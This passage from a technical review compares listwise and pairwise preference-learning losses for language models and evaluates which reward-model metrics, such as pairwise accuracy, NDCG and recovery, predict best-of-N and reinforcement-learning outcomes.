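| Smooth NDCG | – | – | 60.2 | 38.3 | – |

Training on more responses helped even when the loss stayed the same. Going from one pair per prompt to all 28 raised the win rate by 1.6, 5.6 and 8.6 points in the three columns that include both. The number of responses seems to matter more than the number of pairs, since Zhao and colleagues got 58.1 with seven of the 28 pairs. Comparing a listwise method with ordinary DPO on single pairs will therefore show a gain even if the new loss contributes nothing. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, Zhou and colleagues report 26.5% for their method and 15.1% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. That comparison lacks an all-pairs baseline, so it can't show how much of the 11-point gain came from the loss.

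The Plackett-Luce loss was no better than the Bradley-Terry loss on all pairs. It did better in one column, worse in three and tied in the other. This is consistent with the robot results and with the calculation that ListMLE gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

Pairs with NDCG weights beat equally weighted pairs in every column, by 0.2 to 6.8 points. In the Liu experiments, the lead in dialogue is well outside the sampling error, but the lead in summaries could be noise. The lead did not consistently grow or shrink with policy size. It grew from 1.7 to 6.8 points between the two Zhou policies. For the 11-billion-parameter policy that Liu and colleagues trained, it was 1.4 points in summaries and 1.0 in dialogue, compared with 1.2 and 3.1 for their small policy. When Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, NDCG weights did worse than equal weights on two of three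 tests. Their smooth version of NDCG still beat the all-pairs baseline there by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

Changing the pairwise penalty can help nearly as much as using a listwise loss. With the smaller policy in the Zhao column, the hinge loss, which weights all pairs equally, came within half a point of smooth NDCG. ApproxNDCG, another smooth version of NDCG, did slightly worse than the all-pairs baseline. The paper lists ApproxNDCG's average as 59.33, which would put it above the baseline, but the four scores in that row average 58.54.

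Some losses did far worse than the pairwise baseline because their targets didn't suit the data. Liu and colleagues report win rates of 58.6 and 28.9 for a ListNet loss, 8 to 16 points below all-pairs Bradley-Terry. ListNet emphasizes the top of the ranking only if its targets concentrate probability there. Liu and colleagues used win probabilities divided by their sum as targets. With eight responses, this gives the best response at most 23% of the target probability, compared with 64% in the five-response example.

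Squared error did worst, with win rates of 39.9 and 22.0, although regression on the right target is consistent with NDCG in theory. The likely reason is the constant that DPO leaves out. The labels for each prompt average exactly 0.5. With the β = 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used, a score of 0.5 means that a response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the starting policy. No policy can achieve this for typical responses, because the ratio of new to old probabilities averages one over the starting policy's output. This failure therefore isn't evidence against training a separate reward model by regression.

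### Whether emphasis on the top explains the gains

NDCG weights favor pairs near the top of the ranking and pairs that are far apart in quality, because each weight is the difference between two responses' gains times the difference between their position discounts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, if the labels are evenly spaced, swapping the best two of eight responses has about 35 times the weight of swapping the worst two. They replaced each factor in turn with a constant, and the full weights did best on both tasks. This supports including position in the weight, though the difference in quality between responses also mattered.

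Weighting the top of the ranking more heavily didn't help in the other two studies. Zhao and colleagues varied the discount in their smooth NDCG loss and measured win rates with two judges: ArmoRM, which had supplied the labels, and a separate model that compares pairs.

| Variant | Pair-comparison judge | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic discount | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| Discount 1/r | 62.8 | 59.8 |
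| Discount 1/r² | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| Top four positions only | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| No correction of the position matrix | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs | 63.8 | 60.5 |

Both steeper discounts did worse than equally weighted pairs, and so did ignoring the order below fourth place. The smooth loss gives each response a probability of being in each position, and the correction in the fifth row makes each response's probabilities add up to one. Omitting this correction lowered the win rate by 5 to 7 points, far more than the 0.4 to 0.8 points by which the full method led the all-pairs baseline. Making the smooth loss closer to true NDCG also tended to lower the win rate, as its gradient became jagged and vanished in places.

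Zhou and colleagues tried four discounts, from $1/\sqrt{r}$ to $1/r^2$, and got win rates between 40.4 and 43.4. Their reported errors are about 4 to 5 points, so these results don't show whether a gentle or a steep emphasis on the top works better.

In the same study, the results also depended heavily on the score used in the loss. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the full DRPO method reached a win rate of 42.8%, compared with 33.9% for the all-pairs baseline. About half of this gain came from a new score, which averages the log probability per token and adds a margin based on the response's rank. With DPO's usual score, DRPO reached 38.3%. The new score also raised PiRank, another listwise method, from 26.1% to 42.4%. The published ablations test the new score in pairwise training only with two responses per prompt, where it raised the win rate from 28.7% to 31.8%. Without a test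 on all pairs from eight responses, it's unclear how much of DRPO's remaining lead comes from NDCG.

Implementation may matter as much as the loss. Liu and colleagues show that PRO and the Plackett-Luce version of DPO use the same ListMLE loss. But in the Zhou experiments, the Plackett-Luce version won 55.1% of comparisons with the larger policy, and PRO won 37.6%. Search researchers also got different results from two libraries' versions of LambdaMART.

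The loss with the largest effect in these studies doesn't concentrate on the top responses. Haldar and colleagues trained policies on lists of five responses, labeled by a public reward model. Their loss raises a response's score when it counts as a winner and lowers it when it counts as a loser. The best of the five gets 40% of the weight for winners, but the worst gets 54% of the weight for losers. Policies trained with one version of this loss beat their starting models in 55% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 49% to 69% for policies trained with the Plackett-Luce loss. The lead ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points across four policies.

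Part of that lead may come from basic instruction following. The starting models had no instruction training, and the Haldar loss directly makes good responses more likely. DPO's losses depend only on differences between scores, so training can lower them by making bad responses less likely without making good ones more likely.

Haldar and colleagues also compared Plackett-Luce with pairwise DPO after the same number of training steps. Plackett-Luce ranked responses slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.113 instead of 0.100 for the smallest policy. However, a list of five responses contains ten pairs, so if each step processed the same number of examples, pairwise training covered a tenth as many lists. The comparison also measures how well a policy ranks existing responses, which may differ from the quality of the responses it generates.

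Jin and colleagues call one of their objectives LambdaRank, but its formula adds up the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss over all pairs, without NDCG weights. They report average relative gains of 38.9% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and 13.7% on MixEval-Hard. Their method samples ten responses per prompt in each round, keeps those from earlier rounds, and tunes the sampling temperature to get rejected responses that are hard to tell from good ones. They measured these gains for the whole procedure, so the gains aren't evidence for any particular loss.

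### How independent the judges were

A policy trained on a reward model's labels may learn that model's mistakes, and if the same model then judges the results, those mistakes count as successes. Liu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each policy with the reward model that had labeled the data, and Zhao and colleagues used ArmoRM for one of their four tests. Both groups also used other judges, which mostly gave the same rankings. For Zhao and colleagues' smaller policy, smooth NDCG beat the all-pairs baseline by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, and by 0.8 points with ArmoRM as the judge.

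The strongest evidence for NDCG weights comes from human judgments. Liu and colleagues showed people three responses, one from each method, and asked them to choose the best.

| Loss | Summaries, chosen as best | Summaries, rating out of 5 | Dialogue, chosen as best | Dialogue, rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs | 19% | 3.63 | 20% | 3.66 |
| Plackett-Luce | 16% | 3.67 | 20% | 3.66 |
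| All pairs with NDCG weights | 40% | 3.80 | 27% | 3.72 |

The remaining cases were ties. In summarization, raters chose the method with NDCG weights about twice as often as either alternative, a much clearer preference than its 1.2-point lead with the automatic judge. Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller test with 20 raters and 300 pairs split across three comparisons. Their method won 55% against DPO and 54% against NDCG-weighted pairs. With about 100 pairs per comparison, the sampling error is 5 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie.

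Even a real advantage for policies may not carry over to reward models. A policy trained on a fixed list can rank bad responses poorly without much harm, as long as it rarely writes them. A reward model has to score whatever a later policy produces, and a bad response with a high score can spoil both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

### What ranked lists cost

Ranking several responses at once reduces how much labelers have to read. A ranking of eight equally good responses contains about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, if developers fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model. The labeler reads eight responses and one prompt instead of 22 responses and up to 11 prompts. However, the same reading time covers fewer prompts, so the data is less varied.

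The number of judgments depends on how the list is made. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, while inserting them one at a time by binary search takes at most 17. Binary search assumes that preferences are never circular. Choi and colleagues tested what happens when some judgments are wrong. As the error rate rose to 30%, their method lost less performance than training on independent pairs. On one task, it did better with 30% errors than independent pairs did with none.

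Training becomes unreliable when the number of requests to the language model is cut too far. Katkuri and colleagues reduced the number of rankings per training round from four to one, which lowered the total from 728 requests to 182. On the drawer-opening task with three images per ranking, the success rate fell from 74% to 49% with the Plackett-Luce loss and from 83% to 55% with Bradley-Terry on all pairs. Individual runs ranged from complete failure to complete success.

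People's rankings are least reliable at the top, which top-weighted training relies on most. Suppose labelers rank eight responses according to the Plackett-Luce model, with true scores spaced 0.6 apart. Two labelers would agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate among InstructGPT's contractors. Each labeler would put 82% of pairs in the right order but rank the best response first only 45% of the time. Two labelers would rank the same response first 30% of the time.

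A Plackett-Luce loss allows for randomness in labelers' rankings, so enough rankings would still reveal the right order. NDCG weights computed from a single ranking treat the response ranked first as the best. With the weights in the Liu experiments, a labeler's mistake between the best two responses would count about 35 times as much as one between the worst two. Averaging several people's rankings first would reduce the problem but multiply the labeling cost.

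A reward model assigns a given response the same score every time, so its labels have no such random noise, but its errors don't average out either. In the earlier example, a reward model overrates a stock phrase found in 1% of responses. About 8% of lists of eight would contain the phrase, and a response with the phrase would rank first in each of them. A top-weighted loss would then push the policy hardest toward these overrated responses.

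Only one of these policy experiments used rankings made by people. Liu and colleagues trained on about 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, with three ranked responses each. Training with NDCG weights gave a win rate of 27.1% against the reference responses, compared with 25.5% for all-pairs Bradley-Terry, which weights pairs equally, and 23.5% for Plackett-Luce. The test had 155 prompts, so the lead of NDCG weights over equal weights is about two and a half prompts.

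## Which metrics predict the quality of best-of-N selection

The most reliable way to choose a reward model for best-of-N is to sample many responses per prompt, grade them all, and compare the grades of the responses each reward model picks. This takes so much grading that most developers use a simpler measure, such as the correlation between scores and human ratings or the accuracy on a public benchmark. How well these measures predict best-of-N quality depends mainly on whether they compare responses to the same prompt and whether those responses resemble the policy's own. Giving extra weight to the top of the ranking has mattered less, at least for the values of N that researchers have tested.

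### Agreement between prompts and within them

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from a site where the public compares chatbots. The responses came from Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and each already had a reference score, which served as its true quality. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Yet choosing GPT-5's favorite response to each prompt captured only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Landesberg calls this share recovery:

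$$\text{recovery} = \frac{V_{\text{judge}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}},$$

where each V is the average true quality under one way of choosing. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The correlation is misleading because it mixes two kinds of agreement. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, and GPT-5 agreed fairly well with the reference scores about which were which. That doesn't help anyone choose between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With each prompt's average subtracted, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

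$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}} \approx 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47.$$

A judge with the same prompt averages but random scores around them would still have a correlation of 0.41.

The overall correlation can also be misleadingly low for a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores needn't be comparable across prompts. Such a model could rank the responses to every prompt perfectly while its scores correlate poorly with quality overall. Pairwise accuracy avoids both problems because each pair shares a prompt. But scores need to be comparable across prompts when developers select across prompts, for example to filter training data. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models on this kind of selection, keeping 30% of a pool.

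If score and true quality are jointly normal among the responses to a prompt, recovery equals their within-prompt correlation ρ, whatever N is. A response that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above average. If the highest of N scores is on average $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, selecting by score therefore gains $\rho\, m_N$, while perfect selection gains $m_N$. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on about 500 prompts, with four responses per prompt, fits this prediction well.

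| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. Overall correlation would therefore have worked well for choosing among these judges, but it overstates how good they all are.

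Under the same assumption, pairwise accuracy a also determines recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \sin\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

A pairwise accuracy of 65% corresponds to a recovery of 45%, and an accuracy of 75% to a recovery of 71%. If real scores behaved like this, pairwise accuracy would predict the result equally well for N = 4 and N = 1,000. Top-weighted metrics are needed only where real scores depart from this pattern.

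Recovery also has a weakness because it depends on the candidates. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 67% and its overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four responses apart.

### Ties, and asking for a comparison instead

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. For 99% of 500 sampled prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, which left the final choice to chance. Averaging five scores for each response cut these top ties to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

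Asking for direct comparisons helped much more. Landesberg gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs and asked which response was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. With two candidates and equal quality gaps across pairs, recovery is 2a − 1, where a is accuracy with ties counted as half right. This accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, which gives the same recovery figures to within rounding. Most of the improvement came from 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although their reference scores differed. When asked directly, it chose a response in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

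It's unclear whether this gain extends to four candidates. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, comparisons did worse than ordinary scores and used at least twice as many tokens. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is almost four times its recovery on the full set, so those 40 prompts can't have been typical.

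Ties are a smaller problem for trained reward models. In the data Gui and colleagues used, which had 32 responses per prompt, a typical reward model gave some responses the same score on 73% of prompts, but a tie affected which responses made the top four on only 7% of prompts.

### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) resembles best-of-N selection. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in five of them the reward model must give its highest score to the one right response out of four. This measures top-1 accuracy, and random scoring gets 25%. Because the other three responses are all wrong, an accuracy of 70% is a recovery of (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It tests whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between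 right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. Some of that drop is expected because the right answer has to outscore several wrong ones instead of one. If right and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a model that orders 90% of right-wrong pairs correctly will pick the right answer out of four 78% of the time, and out of eight 65% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark, calls best-of-N accuracy the stricter metric because one misordered pair is enough to fail an item. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents became less accurate when they had to find the verified reference among four to seven flawed alternatives. Neither result by itself shows that a model is weaker at the top of the ranking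 than its pairwise accuracy suggests.

To test whether the benchmark predicts the quality of best-of-N selection, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used 113 reward models to select among the responses. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance after selection. Factuality was the best single predictor among the benchmark's domains, and the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

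RewardBench 2's format of one right answer and three wrong ones probably isn't what makes it predictive. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench correlated at 0.97, and other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well. The models were chosen to cover a range of scores, which raises these correlations. Scores on the two benchmarks correlate less for other developers' models, and Malik and colleagues suspect that some of those developers tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

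Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well than those of best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark mostly produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

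Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy in PPO. They had been trained from a model of a different lineage than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy, Tulu 3, shares a base model with Llama 3.1 Instruct, so different fine-tuning was enough to cause the problem. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt, though less. The drop persisted with a weaker KL penalty. Best-of-N results still tracked benchmark scores, which suggests that a mismatch matters far more when training changes the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the finished reward model.

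### What an extreme score reveals

As N grows, the winning score becomes more extreme. Whether the winner also gets better depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues analyze a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus an independent error. If the true reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, a right response with score s must have an error of s − 1, and a wrong one an error of s. By Bayes' rule,

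$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)},$$

where μ is the share of right responses and p is the probability density of the error. The table works this out for μ = 0.5 and errors with a scale of 1. In the last column, the errors are normal but those of wrong responses have twice the standard deviation.

| Winning score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal, wrong responses noisier |
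|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% | 0% |

Normal errors have light tails, so very large errors are extremely rare. A high score is then much more likely to come from a correct response than from a huge error, and increasing N keeps helping. Laplace errors have exponential tails, where each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor. Beyond some score, more sampling doesn't help. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t, huge errors are common enough that an extreme score gives almost no information about quality, and best-of-N falls back to the quality of a random choice.

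If wrong responses have noisier scores than correct ones, best-of-N selection can do worse than random choice even with normally distributed errors, because wrong responses receive most of the highest scores. This could easily happen in practice, since a reward model may score ordinary correct answers consistently but strange or broken answers erratically.

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with N up to 512. With the heaviest-tailed errors, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation between score and true reward was 0.5, and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. A more accurate reward model delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. When bad responses had noisier scores, quality fell beyond N = 32 even with a simulated reward model that ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

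The theory also limits how much a defect at the top can cost for a given N. Changing the average quality of the top-scoring share δ of responses can change the result by at most

$$1 - (1-\delta)^N \;\le\; N\delta$$

of the full range of true reward. A defect in the top 0.1% can cost at most 1.6% of the range at N = 16, but up to 63% at N = 1,000. Selection with N samples depends mostly on the top 1/N of scores.

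### How often reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. The dataset covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following, with a program or answer key to check each response. For each of the 65 pairings of thirteen trained reward models with these five tasks, they computed the tail excess, which is the average correctness of the four top-scoring responses minus the average of all 32. A negative tail excess means that the top-scoring eighth of responses is worse than average.

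Only six of the 65 pairings had a negative tail excess, and all six were in programming.

| Reward model, programming task | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess, points | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
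| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The wrong programs ranked near the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to parse and to include documentation, but less likely to include examples or tests. The failures depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

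All six reward models were also bad at ordering programs overall, with pairwise accuracy between 39% and 54%. A developer who measured only pairwise accuracy on this task would have rejected them.

A formal comparison gave a similar result. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N for each pairing and the other half to test whether that limit helped. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests in total, and the limit clearly helped in nine. The tail excess predicted these nine with an AUC of 0.983, and pairwise accuracy with 0.972. AUC here is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen test from the nine above a randomly chosen test from the other 121. The difference of 0.012 had a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.042, so the two predictors performed about equally well. A measure of how far the top scores spread out, which ignores correctness,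 had an AUC of 0.355, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This weakens the practical case for top-weighted metrics. Best-of-N does depend on the top of the ranking, but a top-weighted metric adds information only if some reward models are good overall and bad at the top, and few in the dataset were. In a separate test with up to 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both question and answer. The evidence is limited because there are only nine positive cases and 32 responses per prompt can't reveal a defect confined to the top 1%.

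The tail excess does have one advantage over pairwise accuracy: it shows the N at which problems begin. Limiting N for the six failing pairings raised correctness on held-out prompts by 9.2 points. Softening the selection, by sometimes choosing responses ranked below the top one, also raised it by 9.2 points.

### Pairwise accuracy on whose responses?

In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several metrics on the same ten reward models. They sampled 256 responses to each of 100 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat and had GPT-4 grade every response. Their metric, RETA, is the average grade of the quarter of responses that a reward model scores highest, divided by the average grade of all the responses. Their versions of NDCG and reciprocal rank depend only on how highly GPT-4 ranked the reward model's first choice.

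As a check, GPT-4 also compared each response in the top-scoring quarter with its own answer. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, between each metric and the resulting win rates.

| Metric | Rank correlation with win rate |
|---|---|
| RETA, top quarter | 0.90 |
| Reciprocal rank of first choice | 0.72 |
| Pairwise accuracy, policy's own responses | 0.71 |
| NDCG of first choice | 0.68 |
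| Pairwise accuracy, preference dataset's test pairs | 0.21 |

The comparison favors RETA because the win rate covers the same quarter of responses. With only ten reward models, the three middle rows are indistinguishable, so checking the top choice was no better than counting correctly ordered pairs. The source of the pairs mattered far more. RAFT-3B had the highest accuracy on the dataset's test pairs, at 83.3%, but ordered only 42.8% of the policy's own responses correctly and had one of the lowest win rates. Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included the test pairs.

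They also found NDCG and reciprocal rank unstable. An ensemble of three reward models ranked second of ten on NDCG when judged by its first choices, but sixth when judged by its second choices. Another model rose from seventh to second. Much of this instability is probably noise, because the metrics use one response to each of 100 prompts. Averaging best-of-N results over many subsets of the pool would reduce the noise.

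One comparison does support measuring the quality of the top-ranked responses. Starling-7B and the much smaller Deberta-0.3B had pairwise accuracies of 77.4% and 76.7% on the policy's responses, and the quarter of responses that each ranked highest were almost equally good. But Starling's first choice had a reciprocal rank of 0.138, compared with 0.055 for Deberta's. Their second choices differed in the same direction, so this is less likely to be noise. Deberta's selections got worse as Chen and colleagues narrowed them to the responses with the highest scores. Pairwise accuracy therefore misses Starling's advantage when N is large.

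### Calibrated probabilities

A reward model's scores also imply probabilities, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated on pairs if, for example, the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning a comparison win 70% of the time. It has top-1 calibration if the same holds for the chance that a response is the best in its list. The paper proves that neither property implies the other.

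A reward model can be calibrated on pairs and still misjudge how often each response would be ranked first. Suppose a third of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Z, Y, X, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. People are then evenly split on every pair, so a perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and is calibrated on pairs. With equal scores, the Plackett-Luce model gives each response a one-in-three chance of coming first, but X and Z each come first for 42% of people and Y for 17%.

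Thies and colleagues measured the top-1 calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, using the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, where a small error can make a response wrong. Thies and colleagues left the effect of calibration on selection and training to future work.

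Calibration can't directly affect which response best-of-N picks, since only the order of the scores matters. In Landesberg's results, recalibrating five judges' scores without changing their order raised overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically the same. Top-1 calibration is useful for other decisions, such as whether to stop sampling or ask a person.

### What to report for a given N

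For N = 2, pairwise accuracy is the right metric, provided the pairs are the policy's own responses and ties count as half right. If the responses have numerical grades, each pair should be weighted by the difference in grade. If a is the accuracy measured this way, recovery, the share of a perfect ranker's gain over random selection that the reward model achieves, is exactly 2a − 1.

For N from about 4 to 16, developers should report recovery at the N they plan to use, along with the number of prompts. The labeled pool should be several times larger than N, so that the rank-based weights described earlier average over many draws. With a pool four times as large as N, the estimate uses the equivalent of about seven responses per prompt, compared with one when the pool is exactly N. Top-1 accuracy works equally well when one response is right and the rest are wrong, but it penalizes a reward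 model too heavily for choosing a second-best response that is nearly as good. If developers can't label a pool that large, pairwise accuracy on the policy's responses is a reasonable way to choose between reward models. NDCG has no clear advantage over pairwise accuracy in these studies.

For larger N, developers should report recovery at several values of N up to the one they plan to use, rather than a single number. They should also report whether responses scoring in the top 1/N are better than average on each task. Gui and colleagues prove that results can look good for every N up to the size of the pool and still fall to the level of random selection at larger N, so these measurements don't predict performance beyond the values tested.

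## Which metrics predict policy quality after reinforcement learning

Measuring how well a reward model trains a policy requires a full training run for each candidate. A metric that predicted the result without that run would save most of the compute, so several research groups have trained one policy per reward model and checked which metrics correlate with the results. Pairwise accuracy usually predicts policy quality to some extent, and no metric that gives more weight to the top of the ranking has clearly beaten it. But the experiments cover so few reward models that many of the differences between metrics could be due to chance.

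### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, opened the question with a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned ten reward models from one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. For every pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement that optimizing the proxy achieved:

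$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where J is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies result from optimizing the proxy and the gold reward with the same settings.

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.75 with this share under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. Kendall's tau was 0.66 under best-of-N and 0.47 under PPO, so the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83% and 73% of the time, respectively. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy could still lead to policies of quite different quality.

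This design probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor of policy quality than it is. The ten reward models share a base model and differ only in how many of their labels were wrong, so accuracy reflects most of the differences between them. Public reward models also differ in their base models, training data and stylistic biases.

Even among such similar models, accuracy left a lot unexplained. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Pairwise accuracy a then determines how much gold reward each extra point of proxy reward brings on average:

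$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

When a proxy reward model is 65% accurate, an extra point of proxy reward brings 0.21 points of gold reward, and at 75% accuracy it brings 0.50. Wen and colleagues found clear outliers when they compared this relationship with their best-of-N results. The gold score hardly ever fell as N increased when one model provided the gold reward, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group.

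Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. Nine public reward models each scored 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with another drawn at random from the ranking, then trained a copy of the Llama model on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained models.

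The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. The original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 pairs labeled by Chatbot Arena users predicted these scores best, and the strongest headline correlation was 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation in those scores for predicting policy quality.

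DPO is also a mild test of the reward model, which only labels responses that the starting policy has already written. The preferred response in each pair is the one the reward model scores highest out of 16. This makes the experiment closer to best-of-N than to PPO, where Malik and colleagues found benchmark scores much less predictive.

### Which pairs and prompts are most informative

A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs in the test set. Wen and colleagues sorted responses to each prompt by gold reward, then built test sets by drawing the better and worse responses from chosen parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N combined a middle-ranked response with a low-ranked one, while those for PPO combined a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one. They attribute this difference to PPO optimizing more aggressively, which moves the policy's responses into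 the upper part of the ranking.

This is some of the most direct evidence for concentrating evaluation near the top of the quality range when reinforcement learning is the goal. It supports testing whether a reward model can tell excellent responses from middling ones, but pairs of two excellent responses weren't the most predictive. The evidence comes from PPO without a KL penalty, and results for a run that stays close to its starting policy might be more like the best-of-N case.

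Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve the prediction of policy quality. Under PPO, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with the outcome, compared with 0.61 for the original RewardBench responses and between 0.53 and 0.60 for responses from three other models. The reported errors were around 0.04, so the policy's own responses have no clear advantage over the closest alternatives. Under best-of-N, the policy's own responses did worse than the original ones, at 0.64 against 0.75. The source of the responses mattered far more in Chen and colleagues' comparison, where one reward model may have seen the test pairs.

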